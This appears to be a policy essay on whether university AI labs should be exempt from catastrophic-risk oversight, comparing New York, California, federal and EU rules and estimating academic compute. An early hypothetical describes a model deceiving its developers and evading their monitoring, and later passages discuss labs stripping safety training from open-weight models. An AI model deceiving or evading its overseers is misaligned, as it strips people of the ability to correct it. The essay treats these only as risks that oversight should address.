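# Should university AI labs be exempt from catastrophic-risk oversight?

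## The argument for exempting university labs

Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Lawmakers worry that such a model could contribute to a disaster, for instance by guiding someone through making a biological weapon. The laws mainly target companies. Universities also do AI research, but some of these laws and bills leave them out.

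New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act treats companies and universities differently. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Suppose a company and an accredited university in New York each train a very large model as an experiment, and each model begins to deceive its developers and evade their monitoring in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. Under the bill text from the New York State Senate, the company must report the incident to a state office within 72 hours, but the university has no such duty if it was doing academic research. California's law has no matching exemption, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

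### University labs and some basic terms

A university AI lab is typically a professor with a group of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. They invent training methods, build tests, look for faults in companies' systems, and train or modify their own models. Their funding comes from a varying mix of public science agencies, foundations, companies and the university itself. Groups at public research institutes work in much the same way, and the term "university lab" covers them if their work is not mainly meant for sale.

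Academic researchers earn doctorates, permanent posts and grants by publishing. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) draws on interviews with researchers who build AI for charities and public services. One of them said the incentives in academic computer science heavily favor the number of papers. The same researcher said that a student who spends months getting a system to work in the field sees other students publish about three papers a year.

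New York's law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. For example, a model might give a small group expert help with a nerve agent. Oversight means review by someone other than the researcher, with the power to require changes, delay or stop the work, or demand reports. A biosafety committee that delays an experiment on an engineered virus exercises oversight, but a colleague who comments on a draft does not.

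Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Laws usually set the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 operations. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, and 10,000 such chips would take about four months.

A model has open weights when its developer publishes the numerical parameters learned in training, so that anyone can run or alter it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, said in a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, that building on published models speeds up his research group's safety work, but that anyone else with the weights can retrain the model until its safety training is gone. Dual-use research has a good purpose, but its results could also do serious harm. For example, a model that predicts which mutations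 let a virus escape human antibodies would help both vaccine designers and someone who wanted such a virus.

### Four premises and two conclusions

The exemption argument, as a full case for leaving university labs out of catastrophic-risk rules, runs as follows:

1. Means: university labs cannot build AI systems able to cause a catastrophe.
2. Motive: researchers without a profit motive face little pressure to cut corners on safety.
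3. Existing checks: ethics boards, peer review and funders already catch what is dangerous.
4. Cost: oversight would cost university research more than it would gain in safety.

Therefore, lawmakers should leave university labs out of catastrophic-risk rules.

The exemption needs some premise of this sort, because a model does not become safer when a university owns it. Opponents of the New York bill raised this point before it passed. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* reproduces a letter in which technology trade groups and think tanks noted that the bill exempted Empire AI, a computing project for the state's universities. If models are inherently dangerous, they asked, "then why exempt any of them?" They took the exemption as a tacit admission that the whole law was unnecessary. That does not follow, because a legislator could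 answer with any of the four premises, or could agree that the exemption was a mistake and bring Empire AI under the law.

The strength of the argument depends on the conclusion it is meant to support. Its weak version concludes only that universities should not face the same rules as companies, and the cost of compliance is nearly enough to justify that. New York requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework, send the state regular summaries of risk assessments, and help pay for the office that receives them. A 20-person research group would struggle with such duties whatever its motives. Universities have argued from cost themselves. The Verge's *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* reported in December 2025 that a coalition of technology companies and universities, including New York University, Cornell and Carnegie Mellon,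 had told New York's lawmakers that the bill was "unworkable". Someone who accepts the weak version can still want a lighter kind of review for university labs.

The strong version of the argument is that university labs need no catastrophic-risk oversight. The law closest to this position may be the European Union's AI Act. According to *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025), the Act exempts research on a system before anyone puts it on the market.

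If the means premise is true without exception, it establishes the strong version by itself. A lab whose best model can do nothing dangerous cannot cause a catastrophe, even if its members would do anything to beat a rival, so nobody needs to inquire into their characters.

If even a few university labs have the means to build a dangerous model, the motive premise is not enough to justify exempting them. Calm and public-spirited people can still leave a dangerous model's weights on a badly protected server, publish a model before anyone has tested it, or test for the wrong thing. At best, the premise rules out one cause of carelessness, while ignorance, bad luck and haste for other reasons remain. Its defenders then have to rely on the existing checks, which means conceding that university labs need oversight and arguing that they already have it.

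The cost premise might also justify the strong version, but only when the risk is very small. If a lab has a one in 100,000 chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss, a review that eliminated that risk would save $10,000 a year on average, less than most reviews would cost in staff time. If the chance were one in 1,000, the review would save $1 million a year. The cost premise therefore depends on the means premise, because what a lab can build largely determines which figure is closer to the truth.

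### Who holds the motive premise

It is hard to find anyone who explicitly applies the motive premise to universities. People mostly imply it by describing the danger as commercial.

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a July 2026 model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm even when they were not at fault. It exempts accredited universities. In the bill's findings, the Institute justifies the liability partly on the grounds that the activity is concentrated in a few "commercially benefiting actors". In a summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, it wrote that "we can't trust the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care". The exemption does not seem to rest on a belief that universities can be trusted, since it also covers cloud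 providers and ordinary users, and applies only to those who are not themselves the frontier developer. A university that trained its own frontier model would probably lose the protection.

Legislators have not stated the argument openly either. When Senator Scott Wiener's office announced the passage of California's law, it described duties for the largest AI companies and public computing power for startups and researchers. At most, this implies a view about which developers need oversight. Wiener and other legislators who wrote state AI laws later called on the companies to reach a safety agreement at once "rather than continue racing", as his office put it.

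Scholars have contrasted profit with the public interest more directly, though usually out of concerns other than catastrophic risk. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that research incentives follow profit as talent, computing power and data concentrate in a few firms, and that universities may lose their standing as independent contributors. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) calls for public laboratories that are financially independent of industry. Neither text claims that independent researchers handle dangerous systems more carefully.

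LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop safer AI, says it chose that legal form to insulate itself from market and government pressures, "which risk compromising AI safety". But LawZero is not a university, and unlike most university labs, it exists to work on safety.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, come closest to stating a general principle. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, they argued that motives other than profit, such as the wish to benefit people, generally favor responsible development and "will rarely push against it". They gave no evidence for this claim, which they used to justify treating the profit-only firm as a worst case. They were writing about companies, but their claim would be nearly identical to the motive premise if applied to universities.

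Bengio's own career is awkward for that principle. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to researchers, Bengio wrote that company heads face real constraints from shareholders and profit. But he also admitted that he had played down colleagues' warnings for years, and called this "motivated reasoning" that let him keep doing work he loved. One confession proves little about university researchers in general, but attachment to one's own research is a motive that doesn't depend on shareholders, and the contrast between profit and public interest overlooks it.

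### The theory of the market race

The motive premise rests on a theory about competition. Askell and colleagues begin with a company that has no rivals. It has some reason to make its products safe, because customers avoid dangerous products, courts award damages and regulators impose penalties. But safety also takes time and money. They then add competitors and assume that the first to market gains a lasting advantage. If one company cuts its testing to move faster, the others expect to fall behind and have a reason to cut theirs. The companies may all end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with more dangerous products. Economists call this a collective action problem, since every company would prefer that all of them were careful.

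Drug companies also value speed, but they have not raced to the bottom in this way. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and market forces make the companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. They also acknowledge that being first is not always an advantage.

People inside AI companies report the pressure that the theory predicts. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in 2026, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe.

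An older mathematical model shows that the mechanism depends little on a market. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random level of skill between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first, and its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A number *e*, which they call enmity, measures how much each team minds a rival's success. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

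Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, its own included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. Against that, the team wins 1/*n* of the time anyway and now runs an extra risk *ε* of disaster when it does. The gain and the loss balance at

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety when that figure is 1 or more. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and disaster follows half the time. With five teams it follows 80 percent of the time. Halve the enmity and the two teams take full precautions, while five teams still bring the risk to 60 percent.

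This calculation applies to any teams that mind losing, whether they are companies, armies or university departments, and it doesn't depend on customers or sales. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the same reasoning to governments, whose officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI system if the alternative were falling behind a rival state.

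When *e* is zero, every team takes full precautions, however many teams there are. This illustrates the motive premise, and it holds because teams in the model skimp on precautions only when they fear losing. The model also assumes that teams know exactly how risky their choices are and never misjudge a danger or forget a step, so the result gives no reason to think real labs would avoid such mistakes.

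In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separates two reasons that AI labs rush: they are competing for a prize, and each bears only part of the hazard that its speed adds. In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research effort, this takes 69 months and the risk is about 4 percent. The contest for the prize accounts for 65 percent of the difference in risk, averaged over the two orders in which the two forces can be removed. In a scenario that starts from a 25 percent risk, its share is 44 percent. Gan took the starting figures from a published scenario and set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed, so the numbers illustrate the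 theory but cannot confirm it. Still, they suggest that removing the commercial prize would leave part of the problem in place, since most of the harm from a university lab's mistake would also fall on other people.

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 participants play a race in pairs. In each round a player chose safe development, which advanced one step, or unsafe development, which advanced one and a half steps and earned more immediately but raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end. The experimenters capped that chance at 10, 60 or 90 percent. Contrary to their two advance predictions, players were no more careful under the 90 percent cap than under the 60 percent one, and a separate measure of players' taste for risk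 did not predict their choices. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had just done so. There were signs that falling behind had a similar effect, though that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. These are only exploratory findings from a game, but they suggest that the pressure to be unsafe comes from the competition rather than the player's character, which counts against expecting scientists to be safe because of the kind of people they are.

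People who infer that university labs are safer because they are outside the market therefore assume that no other competition takes its place. Scientists do compete, above all to publish first, and we need evidence to tell how much this affects their care. People who make this inference also overlook Askell and colleagues' point that markets punish carelessness as well as reward speed. A university lab that gives its models away has no customers to lose, and under an exemption like New York's it has no incident reports to file. Being outside the market removes a pressure to hurry but also some of the penalties for hurrying, and we can't tell from theory alone which matters more.

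### What would count against each premise

The means premise applies to every university lab, so one clear case of a lab training a model with dangerous abilities, or adding such abilities to someone else's open-weight model, would refute it. The lab would not have to use 10^26 operations, because that figure is a legal proxy for danger and a small model trained on the right biological data might be dangerous well below it. A powerful university computer would be weaker evidence, since it shows only what a lab could attempt.

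The best evidence against the motive premise would be cases of scientists skipping precautions to publish sooner, with no money at stake. Comparing accident rates would also help. If university labs have at least as many accidents as company labs doing similar work, the lack of a profit motive is not making them much safer. A markedly better university record would support the premise, provided that both report their accidents equally well.

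Existing checks fail if dangerous projects pass through them without anyone asking the relevant question. Evidence that the committees have no authority over risks to the public, or that they see the work only after its release, would be enough to show this. Supporting the premise that the checks work takes cases in which a reviewer stopped or changed something dangerous, not just a list of committees and policies.

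The premise that oversight would hold back too much useful research is the hardest to test, because research that never happened leaves few traces. It would be weaker if a light review, such as a short screening form that sends only a handful of projects to experts, caught most of the danger, and stronger if labs under comparable rules had dropped valuable, harmless work to avoid the paperwork.

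## How AI laws treat universities

Lawmakers can exempt universities in three ways. A status exemption covers a type of organization, such as accredited universities. A threshold exemption covers anyone below a set level of computing power, revenue or spending. A purpose exemption covers work done for a particular reason, such as scientific research, regardless of who does it. New York relies mainly on status, California on thresholds and the European Union on purpose.

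### New York's exemption for academic research

New York's RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities "to the extent they engage in academic research", according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, a chart from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The March 2026 amendment kept this exemption and the one for Empire AI, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

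The words "to the extent" make this exemption narrower than one that covers everything a university does. A university could be exempt for a doctoral project but subject to the law for a model it trained to sell. But a professor can honestly describe most model training as research, so a court or regulator would have to decide where academic research ends.

The exemption most benefits rich universities, which are best able to pay for compliance. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a short report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heavier duties, such as the safety framework. Morrison Foerster notes that New York defined this upper tier by computing power instead of revenue before the amendment. New York University and Cornell, which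 both run medical schools, take in billions of dollars a year, so without the exemption either would have the full set of duties as soon as it trained one model above the compute threshold. A small college that trained such a model would have only the lighter duties.

New York may still learn of an incident at an exempt university, because its new oversight office must accept reports from the public as well as from developers. A doctoral student could report one, for example. But Gluck points out that the state's law doesn't protect whistleblowers, and a student's supervisor usually controls the student's funding and references.

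Despite the exemption, the AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and universities that had called the RAISE Act unworkable, campaigned against it. In late 2025 the Alliance, which IBM and Meta founded to promote open AI development, ran advertisements warning that the act would stifle job growth. The Verge estimated from Meta's public ad library that the campaign cost between $17,000 and $25,000, and reported that it may have reached more than two million people. The Verge asked the universities in the Alliance whether they knew about the campaign, but none had commented by the time the article was published.

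A university's membership in a coalition is weak evidence of what it thinks about a bill, because the coalition can act without polling its members. The bill already exempted academic research, so fear of their own paperwork would explain little opposition from universities. A more plausible concern is that Meta and other companies might stop publishing open-weight models, which many university labs depend on.

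### A liability bill that lists universities

The Future of Life Institute's model liability bill lists accredited universities among those who are not liable, which at first looks like another exemption based on status. The bill sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at 100 deaths or 500 substantial injuries or illnesses within 12 months, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

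The protection does not cover a university that developed the harmful model, or a parent, subsidiary or affiliate that shares day-to-day management with the developer. The bill makes only frontier developers liable, so a university that trained nothing above 10^26 operations would not be liable even if it were not on the list. The clause therefore reassures universities more than it exempts them. It also does not change other law, so victims could still sue a university for negligence.

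### California's thresholds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as New York's law but has no university exemption.

SB 53's revenue threshold does not exclude the universities most likely to train big models. Stanford's revenue is several billion dollars a year, and the University of California's is tens of billions. This revenue includes tuition, research grants and hospital bills, so it doesn't indicate how much AI a university builds. These universities fall outside the law only because of its compute threshold. If one crossed that threshold, the law would treat it much like a large AI company.

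According to Gluck, California's attorney general can seek civil penalties only from large frontier developers, up to $1 million per violation. If a smaller institution, such as a college with $300 million in revenue, trained a frontier model, it would have to report a critical safety incident within 15 days but would not face these penalties for failing to do so.

SB 53 has one provision for foundation models below the compute threshold, which encourages developers to report incidents but doesn't require them to. New York left this provision out. SB 53's whistleblower protection is unlikely to help in a university lab, even one above the threshold, because it covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and few professors hire anyone for that.

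SB 53 applies to "a person" who trains a frontier model. Courts do not always read "person" to include public bodies, so the University of California might dispute whether the law binds it. Both states define a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A model trained only on DNA sequences might fall outside that definition, however much computing power its training used.

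### Bills in Congress

Representative Jay Obernolte and five co-sponsors introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill has three tiers. Under the July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), a developer is "large" only if it has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months. It is "very large" only if it has more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending.

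The spending test separates rich universities from rich AI companies without mentioning universities, which California's revenue test cannot do. A big university easily passes $50 million in revenue, but to reach the second tier it would also have to spend an average of $333 million a year on developing, training, securing and evaluating AI.

The lowest tier has no revenue or spending test. Any organization "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases the model and disclose critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million a day. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend any frontier developer's work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would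 last 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and could be renewed.

Neither the bill's definitions nor Trahan's summary makes an exception for universities. A university that recruits students across the country would probably count as operating in interstate commerce. But the definition of a foundation model covers only models that someone makes available or uses in interstate or foreign commerce, so a university could argue that an experimental model that never left its own computers did not qualify.

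The July text would also have barred states from imposing their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier models. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. New York's exemption would then have had no practical value, because a university there would have had to report incidents to the federal government instead. Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in December that the new version no longer overrides stronger state laws and that Obernolte had not formally joined it. New York's exemption still could not excuse a university from a federal duty, so if the revision keeps the July definitions, a New York university that trained a frontier model would have to report incidents to the federal government but not to the state.

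The July text lets officials raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. It also requires them to set each threshold so that it covers the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms and chips. If researchers learned to build a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, officials could not lower the compute threshold to cover it, as the text requires. University labs would benefit most, because they tend to work with less computing power.

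Two other federal proposals would require more than disclosure. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, let the Secretary of Commerce block a release, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people.

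Sponsors of the federal bills have described the problem as one of industry. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office announced the SAFE AI outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), which quotes her as saying that "no industry gets to police itself". The announcement refers to companies and frontier labs but does not mention universities. Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three federal bills does not mention them either.

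An exemption would matter more in these licensing bills than it does in the state laws. The California, New York and Illinois laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), so exempting a university from them means the public loses some information. Under a licensing law, an exempt university could publish the weights of a model that a company would need permission to release. Without an exemption, a university lab could finish a publicly funded model and then have to keep it private. Legislators writing a licensing law need to decide explicitly whether to exempt universities, because a compute threshold chosen with companies in mind would otherwise settle the question by accident.

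### The European exemption for research

The European Union's AI Act has two research exemptions, and neither mentions universities. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. Lawmakers wanted to respect the freedom of science, according to Recital 25, part of the preamble that helps courts interpret the Act. The recital also states that researchers should follow recognized ethical and professional standards, but it does not create a body to check that they do.

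The table compares these rules with the American ones.

| Text | Compute line | Further test for heavier duties | Treatment of universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Exempt for academic research |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | No exemption |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | 10^26 | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | No exemption in its definitions |
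| Future of Life Institute model bill | 10^26, which each state may change | None | Exempt if independent of the developer |
| EU AI Act | 10^25, above which the Act presumes "systemic risk" | None | Exempt for research, as is anyone else |

Researchers normally publish their work, but publication can end the European exemption, a problem that *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* raised. Suppose a lab trains a language model purely to study how it learns, then uploads the weights to a public website. Under the Act, the lab places the model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", even if it charges nothing. The lab would therefore have to show that the upload was not commercial, which is easy for a student's project and harder for one that a company sponsored. It would also struggle to rely on Article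 2(6), since anyone could download the model for any purpose.

Applying the law at publication makes some sense for catastrophic risk, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. But some disasters could happen earlier, while the exemption still applies, for instance if a thief copied the weights or the developer lost control of the model during testing. The American laws apply before release, and New York's incident form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

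The opposite worry is that companies can avoid oversight by using rules written to protect science. Article 2(8) applies to anyone's research, and Recital 25 includes "product-oriented" research before a product reaches the market. A company that tests a dangerous model for a year before release can therefore claim the same protection as a professor. It might also argue that a model it uses only to speed up its own AI research has a purely scientific purpose. Recital 25 weakens that argument, because it keeps other AI systems within the Act even when people use them to conduct research. But a model that helps to design its successor could be both a research tool and a subject of study.

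A status exemption avoids this problem, since a company cannot easily become an accredited university. It can, however, work with one.

### Spin-outs, joint labs and modified models

If three researchers at a New York university train a frontier model and then found a company to sell it, the company cannot claim the academic exemption because it is a separate legal entity. But the American definitions of a frontier developer cover whoever trained the model or initiated its training, and the company did neither. Under those definitions alone, the university would be exempt because it was doing research, and the company would have no obligations until it trained the model further.

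New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. If a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a model and kept none, the recipient took on the developer's duties. That would cover a firm that bought a model outright, but not the usual university arrangement, in which the university keeps ownership and licenses the model to the new company. The EU AI Act handles this case better, because a company that puts the model on the market under its own name generally takes on the provider's duties, and Recital 25 confirms that earlier research does not excuse it.

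New York and California both add up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates. If a university controlled a spin-out that trained its own frontier model, the spin-out could count as a large developer because of the university's tuition and hospital income, even if it had no sales of its own. A university with only a small stake would not usually have that control.

In a joint lab, a company might supply the chips and money while university staff run the experiment, so it can be unclear who did the training. If both initiated it, the company still has its duties in New York despite the university's exemption. But the company could write a contract that puts the university formally in charge, then describe itself as a sponsor. The Future of Life Institute's test is harder to get around because it depends on who has day-to-day authority over development, training, evaluation or release,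 so a regulator would look at who gave the instructions rather than who was named in the contract.

When a professor also works at an AI company, it is easier to tell which work is exempt, but the work is harder to oversee. New York exempts the university's academic research, but the company is responsible for any model the professor trains there. The professor can still try a risky method at the university, which doesn't have to report incidents, and take the results to the company. The company would have to report incidents with its own model, but not one that happened at the university.

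Modifying an existing open-weight model is the hardest case and also the most common kind of work. If a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and a university lab uses another 10^21 to remove its safety training, the lab has done 1/200,000 as much computing as the company. Both states and the July FRONTIER text count the original training together with later modifications, so the altered model appears to be a frontier model. On a broad reading, the lab has trained it and is therefore a frontier developer.

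The narrower reading is more natural, at least in California. Gluck's summary of the definition refers to the computing power the developer itself uses or intends to use, and the lab used almost none. The July FRONTIER text likewise refers to an entity that trained a model "using" the required amount of computing power. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines are clearer. Under them, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. In this example that would be about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, far more than the lab used.

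The narrow reading excludes thousands of harmless projects, such as adapting a model to medical records or a little-studied language. It also means that, in both California and New York, the lab that removed the safety training has no duty to test the modified model or report an incident.

The Future of Life Institute's bill would make a frontier developer that publishes weights liable, for five years, for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any model that someone derives from them. A university that derived such a model would pay only if a victim could sue it successfully under some other law. Companies would then have a reason to stop publishing weights or to restrict who may modify them. If they did, university labs would lose models they rely on, even though the bill does not make the labs liable.

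## What university labs can build

A university lab could produce a dangerous AI system by training a frontier model from scratch, altering a model that a company has published, or training a much smaller model on biological data. It could also publish a method that lets someone else build a dangerous model more cheaply. The means premise is much stronger for the first of these cases than for the others.

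### Training a frontier model from scratch

Training adjusts a language model's parameters so that it better predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Researchers usually estimate training compute as 6 × *N* × *T*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *T* the number of tokens. The formula appears in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with two used to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct the model. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, in which case *N* includes only those active parameters. A model with 500 billion active parameters would have to train on about 33 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, the usual legal threshold for a frontier model.

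An Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020 that many universities still rely on, can perform at most about 312 trillion of these operations a second. It spends much of its time waiting for data or for other chips, so 40 percent of the maximum is a good result. At that rate, a cluster of 80 A100s would perform about 10^16 operations a second (80 × 312 trillion × 0.4). The cluster would take 10^10 seconds, a little over 300 years, to reach 10^26 operations.

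Few academics have even 80 chips. In an April 2024 survey for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), the typical academic AI researcher could use four at a time, for days rather than months. Only 17 percent reported training models of under a billion parameters from scratch. One professor at an American liberal arts college had four consumer graphics cards in a desktop computer. Most academics can't rent more chips either. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) found that 85 percent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing.

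The best-equipped universities own hundreds of chips. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) lists 600 H100s, a newer Nvidia chip, on order at the University of Texas at Austin, 384 at Harvard and 300 at Princeton. The week Princeton announced its purchase, Meta announced that it would buy 350,000. Klyman and colleagues concluded that no university could build a frontier system on a par with industry's. Johns Hopkins University's *DSAI Cluster* page lists 120 A100s and 128 H100-class chips, which many research groups share.

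The table shows how long various machines would take to reach 10^26 operations at 40 percent utilization with nothing else running. The calculations use a maximum of about 990 trillion operations a second for each newer chip.

| Hardware | Operations per second | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 A100s | 5 × 10^14 | 6,300 years |
| 80 A100s | 10^16 | 300 years |
| 120 A100s and 128 H100-class chips | 6.6 × 10^16 | 48 years |
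| 600 H100s | 2.4 × 10^17 | 13 years |
| 5,000 newer chips, as in a national research machine | 2 × 10^18 | 19 months |
| 10,752 newer chips, as in Switzerland's Alps | 4.3 × 10^18 | 9 months |

National computing centers come much closer to the frontier line than universities do on their own. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre's Alps supercomputer has 10,752 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, according to *Apertus* (2025). The center and two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, used it to train Apertus, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. By the formula, the training took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of the frontier line. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes training the model on another 2 trillion tokens, which brings the total to about 7.1 × 10^24.

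*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original run lasted about three months and used more than 6 million chip-hours. At that efficiency, which is lower than the table assumes, reaching 10^26 would take at least 95 million chip-hours, or about a year on the whole machine. Alps also runs weather, climate and other scientific work, so the center would have to turn away nearly all other users.

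Universities and public institutes elsewhere have trained models of similar size. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 12.25 trillion tokens, which would take about 5 × 10^24 operations. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory expanded an earlier model to a trillion parameters and then trained it on 6 trillion more tokens. This further training must have taken far fewer than the 3.6 × 10^25 operations it would have needed with every parameter active, because each token passes through only a small part of the model.

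Some public machines could reach the frontier threshold of 10^26 operations sooner than Alps. JUPITER, at Germany's Jülich Supercomputing Centre, has roughly 24,000 GH200 chips, enough to reach it in about four months at 40 percent utilization. Researchers normally get a small share of the machine. In *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026), a study of the fine structure of the human brain, the largest model was trained on 256 chips, and all the training runs together used 9.4 × 10^22 operations, about a thousandth of the threshold.

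A rich university could also rent the chips. At 40 percent utilization, 10^26 operations take about 70 million hours on an H100, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. Several American universities have endowments more than a hundred times that amount. But they would also need engineers, and Klyman and colleagues found that research scientists at companies such as Meta earned nearly three times as much as the average computer science professor.

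Neither universities nor public institutes seem to be catching up. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies released 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, universities released one, and the two jointly released five. The research group Epoch AI chooses these models by hand and keeps adding to the list. A later web edition, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, raised the combined American and Chinese total by 14. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* puts the doubling time for the training compute of notable models at about five months. At that pace, Apertus would cross 10^26 in about 19 months, but its total compute grew by only 13 percent in the 13 months between its first two versions.

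A run of this size would also be hard to hide from people outside the project, because the managers of a national supercomputer would have to agree to give it most of the machine for months. They would probably consider scientific merit and fairness to other users rather than the risk to the public, but a government that wanted a safety review could add one to this approval process.

### Altering a published model

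Modifying an existing model takes much less computing power than training a new one. Labs can fine-tune an open-weight model, which means continuing its training on a small, specialized set of examples. For a model with 100 billion active parameters and 100 million tokens of new text, this takes 6 × 10^19 operations. The cluster of 80 A100s that would need 300 years to train a frontier model could finish in under two hours. Memory is the harder constraint, because the chips have to hold the entire model, including its inactive parameters, along with the records that the training program keeps for each parameter. Labs often get around this by adding a small set of parameters and training only those.

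Some institutes can now retrain all the parameters of a very large model. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute in China did this with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, according to *SLAI T-Rex* (2026). The institute had a harmless purpose, which was to make the model better at operations research, the mathematics of scheduling, transport and supply chains. The model's average score on four tests rose from 70 to 77 percent. Much of the work went into training such a large model efficiently on Huawei's Ascend chips. The team nearly tripled the share of the chips' maximum speed that it could use, and other institutes can use the same improvements.

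The best open-weight models of late 2026 are some months behind the best closed ones. Therefore, if a closed model gained a dangerous ability this year, a university lab might have the weights of a comparable model next year without training anything.

Open-weight models also start with weaker protections. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the nonprofit SecureBio tested how often 52 models refused requests about dangerous biology. The most cautious model refused almost all of them, while the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half. The test measures whether a model will answer, and gives little evidence of whether its answers would help anyone. But a lab that removes a model's safety training, perhaps to study how easily this can be done, may have less to remove than the public would expect.

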